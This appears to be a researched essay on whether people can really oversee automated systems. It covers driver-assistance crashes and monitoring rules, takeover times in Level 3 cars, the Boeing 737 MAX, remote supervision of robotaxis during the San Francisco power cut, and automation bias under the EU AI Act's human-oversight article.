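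Later inquiries concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that still requires a supervising driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. The system either did not detect that its cameras' view was degraded or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency upgraded the inquiry in March 2026, extending it to 3.2 million cars, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. A driver who waits for an alert in such conditions has no protection, and the glare that blinds a camera may impair her vision too.

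Electrek reported two more federal inquiries under way that month, one into 58 incidents of traffic violations, such as running red lights, and one into how Tesla reports crashes. In June NHTSA began examining a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that the driver told deputies he was using driver assistance. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a death in New Jersey, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added others in November. The public versions of these crash records are heavily redacted. They show that a system was on at or shortly before the crash, but not what the driver was looking at or whether the system caused the crash.

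### Drivers on ordinary roads

Crash files contain only the drives that went wrong, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to record 20 volunteers over four weeks of everyday driving. Some had a Volvo that could keep itself in the centre of its lane. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as at the start. The sample was small, but the study shows a change over weeks that a half-hour laboratory session cannot capture.

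In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They soon learned to respond quickly enough to keep the warnings from escalating, then went back to what they had been doing. Alexandra Mueller, who led the research, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing drivers' behavior, but that making drivers more attentive requires better safeguards.

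Canellas and Haga cite a survey that supports this. Many of its 1,212 respondents, all owners of cars with driver assistance, said they were willing to look away from the road or do something else while the system was on. Advertising may add to this willingness. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA arguing that Tesla's safety statistics for Full Self-Driving were misleading and could affect how people use the system.

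Less attentive drivers do not necessarily crash more often, because partial automation may prevent more crashes than their inattention causes. In 2024, however, IIHS and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, studied Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Automatic emergency braking, which gives the driver nothing new to monitor, has a much better record of preventing crashes.

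### Cameras that watch the driver

Regulators have responded by requiring cars to monitor the driver. A small camera on the steering column or dashboard lights the face with infrared so that it works at night. Software estimates where the driver is looking from her eyes and the angle of her head. If she looks away from the road for too long, the car issues increasingly strong warnings. Older systems measure force or touch on the steering wheel, so a driver can satisfy them while looking at her lap.

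The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (2.0)* (2022) calls for mandatory driver monitoring at Levels 2 and 3, escalating alerts, a lock-out for drivers who ignore the alerts and a safe stop for drivers who cannot respond. It also calls for monitoring the paid safety drivers of test vehicles, such as the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

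UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, contains much of this. It applies in the European Union and other places that recognise UN vehicle approvals, and it covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. The car must check whether the driver is physically ready to steer and is looking at the road. If she looks away for about five seconds, it must prompt her to look back. If she does not respond, the warnings escalate, and the car must eventually make a controlled stop. A driver who repeatedly fails to stay engaged cannot use the system for the rest of the journey.

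A separate EU rule, which also applies to ordinary driving, requires new models since July 2024, and all new cars since July 2026, to warn a driver who looks away for too long. The limit is six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h and three and a half seconds at higher speeds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 126 metres in three and a half seconds. These rules tolerate lapses in attention up to a limit that engineers can measure and debate, rather than assuming that drivers never look away.

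Regulation 171 at first required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Later amendments allow them to take their hands off on motorways, under certain conditions. Britain had already approved one such system, Ford's BlueCruise, in 2023. Hands-off driving removes the check for hands on the wheel, so the system relies mostly on the camera to judge whether the driver is paying attention. The eleven early Autopilot crashes suggest that the hands-on check was a poor guide to attention, but a driver with her hands in her lap has to move them further to take the wheel.

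A camera can show where someone is looking, but not what she is thinking or whether she is ready to act. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues, working with Volvo, published experiments in which people supervised a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then a stationary car or a large bag appeared in the lane ahead, and the automation did not react. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although the experimenters had told them about the system's limits. Many had expected the car to deal with it.

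The camera had dealt with lapses of gaze, but in signal detection terms, these drivers still required too much evidence before they intervened. Monitoring is still useful, since a driver who is looking at her phone cannot see the object. The warnings might also work as Mackworth's telephone call did, by breaking up the watch. Researchers will need to test that with sudden failures, because if they counted only glances, they would rate Victor's 21 drivers as attentive. AAA Foundation's *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (2022) reviewed 96 articles on how cars should alert drivers, and most of them reported simulator or laboratory work and relied on measures such as driving performance and eye glances.

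HFES asked for systems that sense a driver's "awareness" as well as her engagement, though no camera can yet sense awareness directly. Another of its proposals avoids this difficulty by requiring the manufacturer to show, before selling a system, that car and driver together are at least as safe as an unimpaired person driving manually, including when the automation fails. The time allowed for the driver to respond would have to include the time she needs to recover from inattention. The manufacturer would have to test the system by making it fail with ordinary drivers who had grown used to it, rather than rely on a manual that tells drivers to pay attention "at all times."

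## The assumption that a person can take over in time

A Level 3 car monitors the road itself, so the driver may read or watch a film as long as she takes over when the system requests it. This spares her from monitoring for long periods, which people do badly, but she may know nothing about the traffic around her when the request comes. A rule for such a car has to rest on the assumption that she can get from the film to full control before the system reaches its limit. Aircraft certification rests on a similar assumption about pilots whose automatic systems fail.

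### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading an email on her phone at 130 km/h when the car sounds a request, because there are roadworks ahead. She has five things to do:

1. Notice: she hears the sound and looks up.
2. Orient: she works out which lane she is in, what is around her and why the car is handing over.
3. Decide: she chooses between braking and changing lane.
4. Act: she puts down the phone, takes the wheel, and brakes or steers.
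5. Stabilise: she settles the car at a safe speed and position.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe a similar sequence. Some experimenters time parts of it separately, such as the driver's eyes reaching the road or her hands reaching the wheel. Most report a single takeover time, measured from the request, or from the hazard's appearance if there is no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

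That measure leaves out the last step, so a driver who wrenches the wheel after one second scores better than one who checks her mirror and brakes smoothly after three. Zhang and colleagues note that in several experiments where drivers had little time, they responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering.

### Ten seconds in a Level 3 car

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of cars with an automated lane keeping system. The system steers and controls speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

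When the system needs the driver, it issues a "transition demand":

- At the start, the car shuts off any film or other entertainment on its own screens, and keeps driving.
- Within 4 seconds, it must make the demand more insistent.
- If the driver still has not responded, it must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than 10 seconds after the start. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

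At a steady 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while it stops. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, the demand must come as soon as the system detects it. That may leave much less than half a kilometre, so the regulation also requires the system to handle an imminent collision by itself, with full braking if necessary. The driver therefore does not have to take over within 10 seconds to avoid a crash, and the rule depends far less on how quickly she responds than it first appears to.

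The regulation makes an exception for severe failures, such as a loss of electrical power or brakes. The car may then begin to stop immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the car can no longer meet the other requirements. The car only has to "aim at" a safe handover, so the driver has no guaranteed time to take over in the failures where she may be needed most.

The regulation also requires the car to check that someone is there to take over. If the driver unbuckles her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second, the car issues a transition demand. If in the past 30 seconds it has not detected at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, it warns her and then issues the demand within another 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go 45 seconds before the first transition demand, which matters little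 as long as the system is working.

Regulation 157 also gives some attention to the last step of the takeover. Once a takeover demand has begun, simply taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. The car may then withdraw its steering assistance gradually. The regulation's main gap is the driver's handheld phone, which the car cannot shut off as it can its own screen. The regulation leaves drivers' conduct to each country's traffic law.

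### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times for different conditions from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Their standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation between experimental conditions, not between individual drivers.

To find out what makes drivers slower or faster, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

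| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Having the eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Looking at something without holding it | 0.29 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it | 1.41 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for audible requests each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better supported, because it also appeared when Zhang and colleagues compared different experiments. Moving the arms back to the controls seems to take longer than understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible.

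Takeover time also depends strongly on how much time people have. People took 0.87 seconds on average when they had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds in another experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare look around and adjust their seat first, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. No single figure describes how fast people can take over, and a rule based on 2.72 seconds would reflect the mix of situations that experimenters happened to choose.

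Drivers may respond more slowly on real roads than in these studies. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove in several conditions, so many of them had practice, whereas the owner of a reliable car may go months between requests to take over. Experimenters also sometimes left out participants who did not respond at all. But nearly all the studies used simulators, and people may react faster when they are in real danger.

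Another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies and associates alerts with takeover times 64.7 per cent shorter and head-up displays with times 14.8 per cent shorter. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit from alerts, about 0.6 seconds. The two reviews also found opposite effects of traffic. Takeovers were faster in heavier traffic in the review of 51 studies, but about half a second slower with traffic in Zhang and colleagues' review. The size of many of these effects is still unsettled.

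Earlier reviewers suggested time limits. One review concluded that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds, the figure in Regulation 157, seemed adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend any limit because their data are mostly averages, whereas crashes come from the slowest responses.

### The slow tail

Response times cannot be negative, but some people take very long to respond, so a graph of the times has a long tail on the slow side. Statisticians often describe such data with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Its two parameters are the median, which is the time by which half of people have responded, and sigma (σ), which measures the spread.

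Take an invented group of drivers with a median of 2.5 seconds and a sigma of 0.5. Their mean takeover time is

2.5 × e^(0.5²/2) = 2.8 seconds.

The share who miss a time limit of t seconds is

1 − Φ(ln(t / 2.5) / 0.5),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a limit of 4 seconds, ln(4 / 2.5) is 0.47. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.94, and 17 per cent of the curve lies above that.

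The second column of results below is for drivers using a phone. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a handheld device raised the estimated takeover time in a typical experiment from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, or by 26 per cent. The same percentage increase would raise the median of the invented group to 3.15 seconds.

| Time limit | Share who miss it | Share who miss it while holding a phone |
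|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 17% | 32% |
| 7 s | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 1.0% |

About one driver in six would miss a 4-second limit even though the mean is 2.8 seconds, so a regulator who knew only the mean could overestimate the safety margin. The phone raises the median by a quarter but nearly quadruples the number of drivers who miss the 10-second limit. Even a small share of missed limits adds up across a large fleet. In a million transition demands, these drivers would fail to respond within 10 seconds about 2,800 times.

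Real drivers may do worse than the curve suggests. It does not apply to someone who is asleep or has had a stroke, and a longer time limit will do little for them. A rule therefore has to set both how long the machine waits and what it does if nobody responds. Regulation 157 has the car stop automatically, but this carries risks because a car that cannot change lanes by itself will stop in its current lane, possibly on a motorway. The regulation does not specify what share of drivers may be left stopped this way.

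Newer rules rely less on fixed times. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, draft Regulation 185, will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object (United Nations, notice to governments, July 2026). The drafters preferred a "safety case", a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe, to strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The draft of the parallel global technical regulation set no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A system that needs a person to take over must first check that she is ready, according to the security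 company AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*.

This approach could deal with slow drivers better than a fixed number of seconds does, if the authorities ask manufacturers for the full range of takeover times and for what happens to the slowest one in a thousand drivers. If they accept an average from a simulator, the approach will be weaker than the 10-second rule.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off. On 10 March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died. The US National Transportation Safety Board took part in both investigations. Its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines what the manufacturer had expected of the pilots.

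The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these engines tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air was enough to set it off. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it completely, they had to set two cutout switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

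Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This rating determined how strict the safety requirements for the design would be. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, act immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. This was consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which told manufacturers to assume that a pilot "will take immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls. The passage that the NTSB quotes gives no number of seconds, so nobody could have compared it with measured response times.

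Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Those pilots had to work out which of several simultaneous problems mattered most, while the pilots in the simulator had only one to recognise.

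Three crews faced this situation. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the crash. They countered several MCAS activations before noticing that the aircraft was repeatedly trimming itself nose-down. The captain set the switches to cutout, returned them to normal, saw the problem return and set them to cutout again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.

On the next flight, a different crew asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude and speed. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots fully countered all but the last few activations.

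The Ethiopian Airlines crew flew four months after the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual, which now described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them there for the rest of the flight. After MCAS activated a second time, the crew discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest that they set them. But the aircraft was still out of balance, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the data are consistent with the switches being back in their normal position. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. A test that measured only the time until the pilots set the switches would have counted this as a success, because they had noticed the fault, identified it and begun the right procedure, even though they never stabilised the aircraft.

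The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It was working from preliminary accident reports, and it acknowledged that training, design and past experience also affect how quickly pilots respond. In 2002 the FAA and the industry had already reported jointly that there was no way to evaluate the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The NTSB also saw a similarity to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew find the right procedure.

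The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. Manufacturers should assess how pilots would respond to all the alerts a failure could produce, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. The FAA should work with human factors experts to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, and then require manufacturers to use them. It should also require cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first.

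When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required revised procedures, simulator training, and new software that compares the two sensors and lets MCAS act only once each time the angle becomes too high. The software makes a false activation less likely and gives the crew more time if one occurs, so the aircraft depends less on a fast response. These software changes apply to one system on one aircraft, while the NTSB's recommendations on method would apply to the assumptions behind every new airliner.

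### One supervisor, many vehicles

Taking over in time is harder for a remote supervisor than for a driver, because a second vehicle may need her while she is still helping the first. Engineers estimate how many vehicles one person can handle, called the fan-out, from neglect time (how long a vehicle can run without attention) and interaction time (how long the supervisor needs to deal with it).

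fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each drone in a search team flies by itself for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. While one drone flies alone, the supervisor can help nine others, so she can handle ten altogether. This works only if each drone needs help just as she finishes with the previous one, and it leaves her no time to rest.

A more cautious version of the formula adds the time a vehicle spends waiting:

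fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A wait of 1 minute nearly halves the number of drones, to 9 / 2 + 1, or 5.5. The drone may wait because the supervisor is busy, or because she has to work out where it is and what it is facing, as a driver does when she looks up from her phone. The formula is a rule of thumb, since the wait grows with the number of vehicles.

Waiting is hard to avoid even in ordinary operation. If ten drones each need help for one minute in ten, at random and independently of one another, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. Independence is the weakest assumption in that calculation, because a storm, a software fault or a power cut can make every vehicle in a fleet need help simultaneously.

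### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile phone networks, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is right. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company said the requests came in "a concentrated spike", according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

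Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published two months later, reports that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The workers answer questions from the cars but do not monitor them continuously, and a car can accept or reject their advice. If all 3,000 cars were on the road and each question took a minute to answer, the simple fan-out formula would allow each car one question every 43 minutes. If 1,000 cars asked at the same moment, the last would wait about 14 minutes. The one-minute answers and the 1,000 simultaneous questions are invented, but they show how a staffing level that works on an ordinary day can fail when many cars meet the same problem at once.

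Speaking to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and thought Waymo should have suspended the service earlier. Waymo eventually instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo later began a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, which should reduce how often they need help.

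Stopping is a sensible fallback for one car that cannot proceed on its own, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a city's streets. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, a remote team may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if it treats each car's request separately. The loss of phone networks can also keep a car from reaching its remote staff, however many of them are on duty.

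### Rules for remote supervisors

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the office of Senator Edward Markey. The office questioned seven companies, and all refused to say how often remote workers help their cars. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can calculate a fan-out or judge whether the companies employ enough remote workers.

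The answers the companies did give varied widely. The average one-way delay between car and remote worker ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard for remote advice. Most companies said their remote workers only advise the car, while Tesla said its workers can drive one remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one.

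Transmission delays are probably a smaller problem for remote advice than the time people need to understand a scene. At 50 km/h a car travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds, but a worker who has just received a question may need several seconds to understand the situation. In San Francisco, the cars first had to wait for a worker to become free. A quick answer can also be wrong. The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

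Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate, Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and his office says he is working on legislation. The engineer Missy Cummings, now at George Mason University, also thinks the power cut showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Aaj TV's *Waymo’s outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. The new UN rules will not meet that need at first, because the working group that drafted them listed remote assistance as a subject for later versions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

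Since 2021 Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres from outside it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to license companies that run journeys with nobody on board in charge of the vehicle.

The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on how often the vehicles need help and how long each request takes, and both change with every software update. A fixed legal maximum would therefore be easy to enforce but hard to set correctly. It would also do little in a power cut, when even ten cars per worker could be too many. After the San Francisco outage, Koopman told reporters that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. A company could provide that proof by simulating a citywide failure with its normal number of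 staff and a damaged phone network, then measuring how long cars wait for help in the worst cases and which streets they block.

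## The assumption that a person will understand the machine and catch its mistakes

A bank's loan officer who reviews a computer's credit recommendations has more time to decide than a driver or a pilot. But she has to know the system well enough to tell a bad recommendation from a good one, and she has to act on that judgement even after months in which the system was nearly always right. The European Union's AI Act will require this kind of human oversight for every "high-risk" AI system. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, as Laux and Ruschemeier report in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

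### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 4, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the loan officer, the list would mean roughly this:

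- Understand: she knows what the system can and cannot do, for example that it handles self-employed applicants badly, and she can monitor it for anomalies.
- Remain aware: she keeps in mind that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which the Act calls automation bias.
- Interpret: she reads a credit score correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist.
- Override: she can disregard or reverse a recommendation, or decide not to use the system at all.
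- Stop: she can halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

An inspector can test the powers to override and stop a system by trying them, but understanding, awareness and correct interpretation are states of mind and much harder to inspect. Even the power to override can be useless in practice if the bank punishes anyone who uses it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites draft Commission guidelines on the related question of which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

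The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must supply a system that makes the five abilities possible. The deployer must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not bind some of the authorities most likely to use the technology.

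These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit, education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

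An older rule does apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive that Jones criticised, restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two articles by comparing a gate with a switch. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a gate, a person who must act before any decision is made. Article 14 requires a switch, a person who can change or stop a process that would otherwise run to its end. If the loan officer signs every refusal without reading it, the bank has a gate but no effective oversight, and her signature may not satisfy Article 22 either. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

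### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. The loan officer makes an error of omission if she misses a forged payslip because the system did not flag it. She makes an error of commission if she follows the system's advice to refuse an applicant even though the file in front of her shows that the advice is wrong.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment with 80 students, published in 1999. As Skitka describes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, the students used a simple flight simulator for eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the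 aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
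| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall, despite the high error rates in the first two rows, which people often cite. With the aid, they gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer where it failed. A regulator who banned the aid because of automation bias would have lowered the students' overall performance.

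The last row is less encouraging about the value of a human check. The aid was right on 88 events out of 100. The people who used it scored 88.7, about what the aid would have scored alone, although they had perfect instruments on the same screen and could in principle have caught all twelve failures.

Experienced pilots made the same kind of error as the students, who might have been unusually easy to mislead because they were only half familiar with their simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they had five other ways to confirm a fire, but virtually all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

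Skitka then asked whether people see the contrary evidence and discount it, or never look. In a written exercise, 70 students imagined that a flight computer indicated a fire in one engine and the gauges indicated a fire in the other. In each of 18 versions, they learned exactly how reliable each source was. On average they showed no preference for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that errors of commission happen mainly because people do not check. The exercise involved no time pressure and no other work, so people in a real cockpit might still see contrary evidence and discount it. But Skitka's conclusion fits the result of *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on AI in hiring, in which the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the system's advice. If Skitka is right, the loan officer's main difficulty is getting herself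 to open the file, which better tools for interpreting the score will not solve.

### Doctors who review AI advice

Most of the recent measurements come from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer. The results range from alarming to mild.

The worst figures for catching a machine's mistakes come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggestion that the experimenters had invented but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 and 46 per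 cent correctly. A real product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would probably not stay in use for long, so the study shows how much a trusted suggestion can mislead a radiologist, but not how often this happens in clinics.

Wang and colleagues published a more realistic test in 2023. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each looked at 200 knee scans, with the patients' histories, and judged whether a ligament had torn. They read every scan twice, at least two weeks apart, once with a working AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order. Their average accuracy rose from 87.2 per cent to 96.4 per cent with the AI. The AI corrected them in 833 of the 8,000 readings, but in 132 a clinician who had been right without it adopted its wrong answer.

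Bauer cites one figure from this experiment, that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors clinicians made with the AI, as an example of Article 14's awareness provision failing. The percentage is correct, but the clinicians made far fewer errors with the AI, about 290 compared with about 1,020 without it. A better measure of over-reliance is how often the AI misled clinicians when it was wrong and they had been right reading alone, which was about a quarter of the time.

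Pathologists seem to have resisted wrong AI predictions better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which they made 5,264 observations with AI assistance. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of these, and in 12 of those 120 the pathologists became less accurate by adopting it. That is 0.2 per cent of all observations, but one in ten of the wrong predictions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, put automation bias at about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though the experiment may have had too few cases to tell. However, time pressure did seem to pull people further towards the wrong answer, which matters for an office that sets a quota of files per hour.

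Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In one experiment, professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and on average were no more accurate with them than without. The Act warns only about over-reliance, and a loan officer who takes that warning seriously may start to overturn good recommendations.

### What a reviewer adds

A rule that requires review assumes that the machine and the reviewer together will make fewer mistakes than the machine alone. Whether they do depends on three numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that a credit system errs in 5 per cent of cases, and that the loan officer catches 40 per cent of its errors but overturns 2 per cent of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases:

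1. The system gets 500 wrong. She catches 200 of these, and 300 remain.
2. The system gets 9,500 right. She overturns 190 of these.
3. The final number of errors is 300 + 190 = 490.

The error rate has fallen from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent. The bank has paid for 10,000 reviews and removed ten errors.

In general, if the machine's error rate is e, the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, and she wrongly overturns a share f of its correct outputs, then

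final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Review reduces errors only if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. In the example the reviewer's ratio is 20 and the ratio she needs is 19. If the machine improves and she does not, she soon does more harm than good:

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review | Ratio of c to f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.6% | 4 |
| 5% | 4.9% | 19 |
| 1% | 2.6% | 99 |

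As the machine improved and a real reviewer came to trust it, she would probably overturn fewer of its correct outputs. The vigilance experiments suggest that she would also catch fewer of its errors.

The knee experiment shows that review can work much better than this. The AI was wrong in about 9.1 per cent of the readings. The clinicians caught two-thirds of those errors and overturned fewer than one in a hundred of the correct diagnoses, which left an error rate of 3.6 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent when they worked alone. They had the skill to check the AI's diagnosis against the scan and the patient's history, whereas a loan officer who sees only a score and a name has no independent evidence to check the score against.

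Doctors do not always add this much to the AI's performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with a language model than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it for a first or second opinion. But doctors and the model together did not clearly outperform the model alone.

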